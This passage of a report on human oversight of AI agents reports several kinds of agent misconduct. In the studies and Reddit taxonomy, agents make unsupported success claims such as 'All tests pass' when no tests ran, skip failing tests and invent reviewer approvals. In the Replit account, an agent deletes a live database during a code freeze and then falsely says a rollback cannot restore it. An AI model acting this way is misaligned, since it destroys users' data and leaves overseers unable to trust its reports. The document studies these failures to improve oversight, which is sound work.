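Anthropic's data lend the view some support. Only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appeared to be irreversible, although Claude made this judgement and the figure doesn't come from permission prompts. Anthropic recommends its automatic check for tasks where the burden of manual approval outweighs the added safety, but advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

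### Whether users judge the risks well

The calculation is sound advice, but users have to estimate p, d and L, whereas they feel c, the effort of checking, immediately. Their estimates of p may be unreliable, since programmers who left a silent defect in place were nearly as confident as those who fixed it. They may also overestimate d. People in that experiment often made checks that could not have revealed the defect, and 51% of Wu and colleagues' respondents reported difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. L is hard to judge when the prompt doesn't show what the command will change or whether the user can reverse it. Uncertainty about these quantities needn't always lead people to check too little, but it may do so because the effort of checking is more obvious to them than the benefit.

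In Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. This suggests that developers with more at stake do not review actions more closely.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Because the data are self-reported, people who know about incidents may also be more willing to admit their shortcuts.

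Three of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they paid less attention to prompts because they had protected themselves in other ways, for example by confining the agent to an isolated environment where it could do little damage. A defender of the cost-benefit view could argue that such protections make L small. But Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy added more safeguards to compensate. These developers also tended to approve more actions without close review, so prompts may get less attention when agents have more freedom.

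Developers who review code carefully do not reliably review permission prompts carefully. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve several sensitive kinds of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands, without close review. Seeing concrete changes may make people more careful, or careful people may be more likely to inspect diffs.

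The testers' behaviour is harder to use against the cost-benefit view, because they had nothing of their own to lose and so, on that view, had little reason to read the prompts. Even the decline during a session could be partly sensible, because 50 harmless requests are evidence that the next one will be harmless too, as long as it is of the same kind. But a user who has stopped reading can't notice when the next request is of a different kind, such as a command to delete something.

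The person who saves time by skipping a check may not be the one harmed by the agent's mistake. If an agent deletes branches on a shared server, colleagues lose their work, and if it exposes customer records, the customers bear much of the harm. A developer who considers only their own time and losses can weigh them accurately and still check less than colleagues and customers would want.

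## When the agent's own report is wrong

People who let an agent work without approving every action often judge the result by the agent's final message. The same model did the work and wrote the message, so if it misread a page or never ran a check, the message can contain the same mistake, as happened with the log of the pizza order. A user who reads only the message has nothing to compare it with.

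*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that an agent writes the report its user sees, which is new. Research on trust in automation assumed that a designer had chosen what the operator would see, such as a gauge or a warning light. The software that runs a coding agent usually also keeps a record of every operation as it happens, which the model doesn't write, but this record is long and few users read it.

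### Four ways a report can mislead

The examples below are invented variations on the Lisbon booking.

| Problem | What the agent did | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Read "7:10" on the airline's page as an evening time, though it meant the morning | "Your evening flight back is booked." |
| Omission | Booked the right flight but also paid €30 for a seat | "Your evening flight back is booked." |
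| Plan abandoned without notice | Planned to compare three airlines but looked at only one | "Your evening flight back is booked." |
| Unsupported claim of success | Clicked "pay" and never opened the confirmation page | "The payment went through." |

The first three reports are identical, so the user can't tell from the wording which problem they have, or whether they have one. Only the honest mistake makes the sentence false. After an omission or an abandoned plan, everything in the report may be true. The unsupported claim may also be true, because the payment probably did go through, but the user has no good reason to rely on it, since the agent never checked.

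None of these reports is evidence that the agent meant to deceive anyone. The agent may have misread something, summarised its plan instead of its work, or learned in training that ending a report confidently wins approval. To establish intent, a researcher would at least need to show that the agent had the correct information and wrote something else in order to mislead.

### Plans, actions and reports in 5,851 sessions

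Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared what coding agents planned, did and reported. They used the first release of SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. The release contained 355,942 operations, such as opening a file or running a command, across 5,851 sessions from 205 projects. Claude Code accounted for 83% of the sessions.

A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the steps the agent said it would take and the claims in its final message. The researchers then sorted the steps, operations and claims into six types, including reading, writing and running commands. In the 2,646 sessions that had both a plan and a record of operations, they measured how far the agent departed from its plan:

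divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the sequence of planned steps, |P| is their number, and L is the sequence of operations. LCS(P, L) is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both, even if other steps come between them. Suppose an agent plans to read the code, change it and run the tests, but it reads two files, changes one and stops. Two of the three planned steps appear in the right order, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

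The average was 0.36, close to this example, and agents did not carry out an average of 28% of their planned steps. Both figures are rough. The measure counts a step as done even if the agent changed a different file from the one it planned to change, which makes divergence look too low. But the researchers combined formal task lists with plans from the agent's running commentary, and these overlapped little, so some apparent departures may be differences in wording or order.

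Leaving a plan isn't necessarily a fault. An agent that discovers the bug is in a different file should change course. Developers were no more likely to modify or remove the agent's code later when it had strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). The danger is that the user goes on believing in the original plan, so the researchers also tested whether reports resembled the plan more than the work:

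index = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

R is the sequence of actions the report implies. If the agent in the example reports that it changed the code and ran the tests, both claims match the plan but only one matches what it did, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents diverged further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55), even after controlling for the lengths of the plan, record and report. Reports followed the work when agents kept to their plans, but tended to resemble the original plan when agents strayed from it.

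Some of this pattern could come from the labelling. The researchers classified plans and reports by their wording, but operations by the tool and command. If they mislabelled an operation, the agent would seem to have departed from its plan, and even an accurate report would seem to match the plan better than it matched the work.

### What the reports left out

The median session had 59 operations, and the median report contained four claims. On average, reports referred to only 9% of the operations. Coverage was low largely because the reports were short, and readers wouldn't want a summary that listed every operation. Each claim could match only one operation, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 operations.

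Which operations are missing from the agent's report matters more than how many, but the omission rate counts them all equally. About 0.3% of all operations matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Leaving out one of those could be worse than leaving out 50 file readings.

The researchers also tried to measure how many claims had support in the record, but their method failed. They checked the language model's verdicts by hand on 99 claims that simple matching rules had not settled. The model and the human coder agreed on only 56% of them. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model judged 67% of the claims supported, compared with 36% for the human.

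Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's finding that 35% of all claims lacked support. The hand-coded figure isn't a usable rate either, because they deliberately sampled claims from each of the model's verdict categories. The model extracted plans more reliably. Of the 171 steps it listed from 50 passages, 138 were actually in the text, and in 41 passages it missed no clearly stated intention.

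The hand-checked claims are still useful as examples.

| Claim in the report | What the record contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | The agent read files and searched the tests for text, but never ran them | No |
| "Created PR #117." | The agent looked up the results of automatic checks, but never opened a pull request | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | The agent combined two versions, edited the conflicts and saved the result | Yes |

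A developer who reads "All tests pass" will probably take it as the strongest evidence in the report, but in this case there was no test result. A software company could have its interface check the record for a test run and warn the user if there isn't one. This check wouldn't require judging whether the code is right.

### What users complain about

Session records show what agents did but not what bothered their users. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) started with 163,487 posts published between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI agents and language models. They looked for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user had not expected, and left out general complaints and tasks that were too hard for the model. They read posts themselves to build a list of failures, and used GPT-5.1 to find categories they had missed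 and to label the whole collection.

The result was 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories and seven groups.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running for hours without progress |
| Failure to follow instructions or plans | 26.8% | Departing from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting an action the agent never took |
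| Overstepping authority | 15.7% | Deleting files without asking |
| Breaking social norms | 6.8% | Agreeing with a user who is wrong |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| "Deceptive optimization" | 1.9% | Skipping failing tests instead of fixing the code |

Misrepresentation covers false accounts of the agent's own actions (679 cases), of files and other things it works on (213), of its tools (204) and of sources it cites (52). One user discovered that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had said it had. Agents also understated what they could do. One told a user that it couldn't send e-mail, although it had access to a Gmail account. A separate category, with 763 cases, covers departures from an expected or agreed procedure, including an approved plan.

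An agent's work counts as "deceptive optimization" if it appears to succeed but misses the user's real goal, even if the agent didn't intend to deceive. For example, an agent that marks failing tests as "skip" may have treated a test run with no failures as the whole task.

Mittal and colleagues then showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users, who each judged five of the 23 categories. Participants expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). They rated false accounts of the agent's own actions as both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, and nearly half of the ratings came from people who had not experienced the failure, so some of these ratings are guesses. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice, perhaps because they knew only about the failures they had noticed.

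### Why complaints can't give a failure rate

It would be wrong to conclude from the Reddit posts that 17% of agents' reports are false. The 17% is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks went well without anyone writing a post. The number of posts about a failure depends on more than how often it happens:

posts = N × f × v × w

N is the number of tasks, f is the share in which the failure occurs, v is the chance that the user notices it, and w is the chance that a user who notices it writes a post.

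Complaints will tend to undercount plausible errors because fewer users notice them. Suppose that, in 10,000 tasks, agents get stuck in a loop 100 times and give a false report 200 times. Every user notices the loop, but only one in five notices the false report. If a tenth of those who notice write a post, there will be ten posts about loops and four about false reports, even though false reports happened twice as often.

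In the survey, the share of participants who had experienced each failure had almost no correlation (0.03) with the failure's ranking on Reddit. Participants also had trouble recalling failures without prompts. Before reading any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure, and nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later judged that category were familiar with it.

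### How often users push back

Recorded sessions at least include work that drew no complaint. The later version of the *SWE-chat* collection (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output in 45.7%. Pushback could be a correction ("you changed the wrong file"), a rejection ("undo that") or a report that something didn't work. In one case, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

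These users were clearly not accepting everything. Corrections also include changes of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead", so the 45.7% isn't an error rate. The figure is also uncertain because a small language model labelled the messages. In a test on 100 of them, its labels for whether a message was pushback matched those of human coders 79% of the time.

Users often stepped in before the agent had changed anything. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last operation was presenting a finished plan, although plan presentations made up only 0.1% of all operations. This fits Anthropic's finding that users reject plans far more often than permission requests.

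Users could push back often and still miss most errors, because a false report that nobody questions leaves a session that looks as smooth as one in which everything went well. The sample is also unusual, because developers had to install a logging tool and share their sessions publicly, and about 16% of sessions came from the tool maker's own project. The data also exclude sessions in which the developer gave up on the agent's work entirely.

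In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 problems that developers had challenged in 20,574 sessions from SWE-chat's first release and another collection. Inaccurate reporting by the agent played a part in 22.6% of these problems. The overall rate of problems fell over time, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents made more false reports, since the share can also grow because other problems become rarer.

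Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for overselling, which includes overconfident, misleading or false statements about success. Baumann and colleagues report that Transluce found overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Transluce says the cases it counted were severe and included false claims that a second agent had reviewed and approved the work.

The two percentages are compatible because they measure different things. Tang and colleagues' 22.6% is a share of the problems that developers noticed and challenged, while Transluce's 1.8% is a share of sessions and counts only severe cases. Neither percentage is the chance that a given report contains a false statement.

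### The Replit database

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a company's live database and then gave its user false information about whether he could get the data back. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs. Most details come from his posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

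Lemkin had spent nine days building an application for a database of business contacts. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a copy of a report by The Register. He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025), and he had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

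Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin had complained of unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data before the agent deleted the database. He wrote that he had returned to Replit eagerly "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes", in a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

On the ninth day, Lemkin found the database gone and asked the agent whether it had deleted it without permission during the freeze. His screenshots show the agent admitting a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and claiming it had "panicked". The deletion was real, but the agent's confession is no evidence that panic caused it, though it is easy to take as an explanation. The agent wrote it after the event, in answer to an accusing question.

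The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. According to The Stack, he seemed to believe this, although Replit's own documentation stated that a rollback also reverses changes to the database. After recovering the data, he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reports instead that he recovered the data manually. Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or might not have known about the recovery options, and the false statement is consistent with either explanation.

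Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. He also announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent could plan without touching live code.

Over-trust explains only part of the incident, because nobody had a chance to approve the deletion. Lemkin had asked to see changes first, but the agent made this one without showing him. Unlike the testers who approved a dangerous command on their screens, he could not have prevented it by reading more carefully. The freeze was an instruction to a language model, and nothing in the software prevented the agent from reaching the live data. Separating the databases deals with this directly.

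Lemkin had noticed the earlier violations of the freeze but kept working with the agent, relying on an instruction that had already failed. Replit had not yet introduced its planning mode, but he could have kept a separate copy of the data or stopped using the agent on a live system.

Lemkin's initial belief in the agent's claim about the rollback is the clearest case of over-reliance on an agent's report. He could have checked the claim by reading the documentation or trying a rollback. If he had kept believing it, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

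## Ways of getting people to check, and how well they work

Designers have tried to get people to check what an AI system proposes or reports by interrupting them before they accept an output, making checking quicker, showing better evidence and asking for approval less often. Some of these measures reduce over-reliance in experiments, but people still accept many wrong outputs, and they may also reject more good ones.

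### Thinking before accepting advice

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think about a decision instead of accepting advice at once. Medical checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" are examples. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on AI advice with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and estimated how much carbohydrate each substitute would save and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

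Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to either answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. All three worked about equally well. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
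| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with an immediate explanation and 48% of the time with a forcing design. That is a substantial improvement, but people without AI did much better than either group on the same meals.

Forcing did not raise accuracy overall. It seems to have made people reject some good suggestions, which cost about five percentage points on the meals where the AI was right. It gained 19 points on the others. If e is the share of advice that is wrong, forcing raises accuracy only when:

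e × 19 > (1 − e) × 5, or e > 21%

The five-point loss is a rough estimate, so the threshold is too. But it shows why forcing may not suit a very reliable agent. If the agent were wrong 5% of the time and people responded in the same way, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly four points. It would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong output did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a payment, but probably not of a web search.

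Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. The direct comparison only partly supports this. People found the forcing designs more complex, but their wish to use the system did not differ significantly (3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 with immediate explanations). The better evidence is that people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chooses designs by user ratings could therefore end up with one that lets more errors through.

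Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others. When the advice was wrong, the share of them who chose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups got better at choosing the ingredient to remove.

### Questions about an agent's plan

A plan has several steps, any of which could be wrong. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. They planted one fault in each of three plans, either a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, including any fault.

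After a first look at the plan and draft, one group went straight to the final assessment. A second group chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed about the task, either picking from suggested answers or writing their own. A third group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth group answered both kinds of question. Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers used to judge whether each participant had found the fault.

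People who answered the assumptions question over-relied significantly less than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no question to answer, who fell in between. The experiment therefore supports asking the assumptions question rather than the what-if question, but it is only weak evidence that asking the assumptions question is better than asking nothing. It may understate the benefit, because people without a question also rated the output twice and could earn a bonus for good feedback, so they probably checked more carefully than most users would.

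A second analysis in the same paper contradicts the simple averages, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, that group appears the least accurate, with 0.45 times the odds of a correct assessment compared with people who were asked no question. The model exactly reverses the order of all four groups. It also shows people doing better on the faulty tasks, although they did worse on those tasks in the averages. Both reversals would make sense if the model had predicted mistakes instead of correct answers, in which case the assumptions question would have clearly beaten no question. The paper does not confirm this, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

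Answering both questions also did not significantly reduce over-reliance, although people found it more helpful than answering only one. As with the meals, people's opinions of a measure were a poor guide to how well it worked.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the questions may help. Five had looked at the draft first and paid less attention to the plan. The questions prompted people to go back to the plan, and often to the source material too. One participant, who had not known where to start, noticed that a step seemed to rely on information the AI did not have.

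The assumptions question may work better because it directs people to something that could be wrong, while imagining that a step fails mainly shows how important the step is. In the Lisbon example, a user who asks what the agent has assumed about the return flight may notice that the plan allows any time of day. Imagining that the return search fails will make them realise that they could be stranded, but it won't show them that the plan leaves out the word "evening".

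### Making a check cheaper than the task

Another approach is to make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, much as in the cost-benefit rule for permission prompts. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

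Suppose someone needs 20 seconds to solve an easy maze and 15 seconds to check an AI's explanation of its answer. The explanation saves them only five seconds. If a hard maze takes three minutes to solve and the explanation still takes 15 seconds to check, it saves them 165 seconds, so checking becomes much more attractive. (These times are invented.)

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies of over-reliance with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people over-relied about equally with and without explanations. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, and explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. People also over-relied less when they could earn more for a correct answer. In the last study, explanations were worth more money to people when the explanations were easy to understand or the task was hard.

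These results help explain why explanations failed in many earlier experiments. Reading an AI's explanation of a text can take about as much effort as reading the text itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe cognitive forcing as changing how much effort each choice takes. They note that forcing reduced people's reliance on correct advice as well as wrong advice.

Mazes are a favourable case, because everything needed to check the answer is on the screen. If an agent says it chose the cheapest evening flight, the user has nothing to check that against. A link to the departure time on the airline's page gives them something they can check in a few seconds, but it can't help if they don't think to check. The requirements-and-assumptions interface for web-browsing agents used such links. People who found errors seemed to find them faster with it, but people did not find more errors.

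Partial explanations, which de Jong and colleagues studied in 2025, instead add effort by leaving out part of the AI's reasoning for the user to work out. In their review of earlier work, Ghosh and colleagues say that designs like this have reduced over-reliance without making people less accurate, and have sometimes helped them learn.

It is less clear that this would work for an agent's plan. A user who finds that "evening" is missing would have to decide whether the designer left it out as an exercise or the agent forgot it. It would be safer to leave out part of the reason for a choice than part of the choice itself.

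### When adding a person makes the result worse

All of these measures help only if the person checking improves the result, which often doesn't happen. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

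People with AI generally did better than people alone, but often not as well as the AI would have done without them. In the meal experiment, the AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals, while people who had its advice picked the right one for 56% or 57%. They would have done better to copy the AI every time, as would the dermatologists who used CORA.

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in *Communications of the ACM*, attributes such losses mostly to people's failure to override wrong suggestions. It also cites work led by Susanne Gaube, which found that people with a lot of experience in a field can distrust AI too much. Either mistake can cancel the benefit of a second opinion.

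A simple calculation shows how little unnecessary interference it takes. Let e be the share of an agent's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer puts right, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review improves accuracy only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose an agent gets 95 of 100 bookings right. A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong bookings but spoils 3% of the correct ones would fix 2.5 and ruin 2.85 on average, leaving 94.65 correct. Editing similarly made the alarm plan worse in the planning experiment.

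The meta-analysis also found that combining people with AI tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI alone, and to worsen it when the AI was better. On average, the combination worsened performance when the task was to choose between options, and did significantly better when the task was to create something, such as a text.

These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most people had used an agent. There are also reasons other than accuracy to involve a person, such as having someone take responsibility for a decision or stop a rare error that would do great harm. Still, the pattern suggests asking people about matters they know more about than the agent does. A traveller, for example, knows best when they want to fly home, but is unlikely to improve the agent's choice of search command.

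### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that overseeing agents erodes the attention, judgement and expertise it requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired users who approve whatever reads smoothly could help train the next agents to write plans that are easy to skim.

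The paper relies on existing evidence rather than a new experiment: research about people who lose skills after long use of automation, developers' accounts of losing focus, and early findings that people who write essays with a language model show weaker connectivity between brain regions. This evidence makes the claim plausible, but most of it concerns people who let a system do a task for them. Someone who spends the day looking for an agent's mistakes may be practising a skill. The essay research also didn't measure whether anyone became worse at finding errors.

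The evidence is stronger for short-term loss of attention than for long-term loss of ability. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but a night's rest might have restored their attention. In the silent-defect experiment, programmers fixed more defects once they had learned what they had missed, which suggests that oversight can improve with quick feedback. To test for long-term loss of ability, researchers would have to follow overseers for months and measure how well they find errors without the agent's help.

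Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works. They also think agents are changing too quickly for users to keep up. This is a fair reason not to rely on adaptation, though it doesn't show that it will fail.

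Their list of remedies is useful even if the central claim proves too strong. It has six groups:

- **Strategic friction** makes users think, for example by asking for their own view first or asking what assumption an approval rests on.
- **Decision design** determines which actions need approval and whether users review them singly or in batches.
- **Behavioural monitoring** looks for signs of failing oversight, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
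- **Training and exercises** include regular practice at doing the task without AI.
- **Workload and scheduling** covers breaks, shifts and changes of task.
- **Role design** gives the job to someone who has the expertise and doesn't benefit from approving the work.

Most of these ideas come from other fields, and some have been tested more than others. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of asking people for their own view first. Other ideas are new, such as checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user gets tired.

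One of the most practical suggestions is to plant known errors, or canaries, in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. This gives an organisation an estimate of the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, which approval logs can't provide. A precise estimate takes many canaries, though. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 has a detection rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and the system must block any that the reviewer approves from taking effect.

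Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees. Reviewers may also learn to score well without checking better. If a company rewards long reviews, for example, they can leave the page open while they do something else.

### The case for fewer human checks

A designer can make safety depend less on people staying alert. Software can run tests, undo changes and block actions outside set limits, and it applies the same rule to the thousandth action as to the first. Anthropic's automatic check, for example, stopped far more of the dangerous test commands than people did. Replit separates development and live databases, which protects live data even when nobody is paying attention.

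These protections still miss many plausible errors. A spending limit of €250 won't stop a payment of €214 for the wrong flight. Free cancellation within 24 hours of booking doesn't help a traveller who discovers the mistake on the day of the flight. Limits and reversals mostly reduce the damage from an error, and someone or something still has to notice it.

The two positions overlap a good deal. Mitchell and colleagues' own list includes limits on what an agent may do without approval, automated checks, and batch review. In the currency task of the planning experiment, supervisors approved each action in turn, and the agent never made the second transaction. Batch review might have made the missing transaction easier to notice by listing everything the agent had done next to the original request.

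When a system has fewer human checks, it is safer to choose them by how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. Waiting until something looks wrong would be risky, because the experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed thought that more serious failures were harder to notice.

People who check less often may find each check harder, as Bainbridge warned about operators who seldom take control. This matters little for someone who books two trips a year, but more for a database administrator who approves one deletion a month and no longer does the routine work that would show whether the deletion is safe. For such jobs, it seems sensible to add practice without the agent.

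### One purchase with a single approval

These ideas could work together in the Lisbon flight example. Before the agent writes a plan, the user confirms a short list of requirements: an outward flight on Tuesday before noon, a return on Thursday after 6 pm, and a total price of no more than €250. Because the list comes first, a fluent plan can't change what the user checks it against.

The agent then states its assumptions, such as one passenger, hand luggage only and any airline. It can search and fill the cart without asking, since the user can still discard the result. A separate program reads the dates, times and price from the airline's cart and compares them with the list. If the return leaves at 07:10, the purchase stops. If the program can't read the time, it tells the user instead of marking the requirement as met.

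The user gets one approval request, just before payment. It shows the airline's details next to the requirements, with the assumptions below. The user no longer has to remember the original request or search through a trace to judge it.

| Part of the design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record the requirements first | Partly tested: answering before seeing advice reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment, but writing down requirements for an agent is a different task |
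| Show the assumptions | Partly tested: a question about assumptions did better than a what-if question, but not clearly better than none, and a list of assumptions did not help web users find more errors |
| Check the cart independently | Proposal: the comparison is simple, but its effect on users' decisions needs testing |
| Ask only before payment | Proposal: refusals fell as prompts accumulated, but that experiment did not compare one prompt with many |
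| Use all four together | Proposal |

The independent check is probably the most valuable part, because it doesn't depend on the user's attention and uses a record that the agent did not write. It works only for requirements that the user has stated and a program can measure. If the user forgets to ask for an evening return, the 07:10 flight will pass the check. The user would also have to judge whether a hotel is "nice". The single approval is the user's last chance to notice these problems, but a row of passed checks may make them less likely to look, which would be worth testing.

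### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret or override its output, and stop the system or decide not to use it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

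Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "High-risk" refers mainly to particular uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and to AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants could therefore fall under Article 14, but one that books a holiday or edits a programmer's code does not do so merely because it is an agent.

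These duties do not apply yet. They were due to cover the listed uses from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an EU amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since planted errors lowered the scores of the physicians in the Lahore trial despite their training. Article 14 goes beyond awareness by requiring effective oversight, but it doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can do it.

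For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Article generally forbids anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This guards against one person's lapse of attention, but less well against a plausible error, because two people comparing the same similar-looking photographs may make the same mistake.
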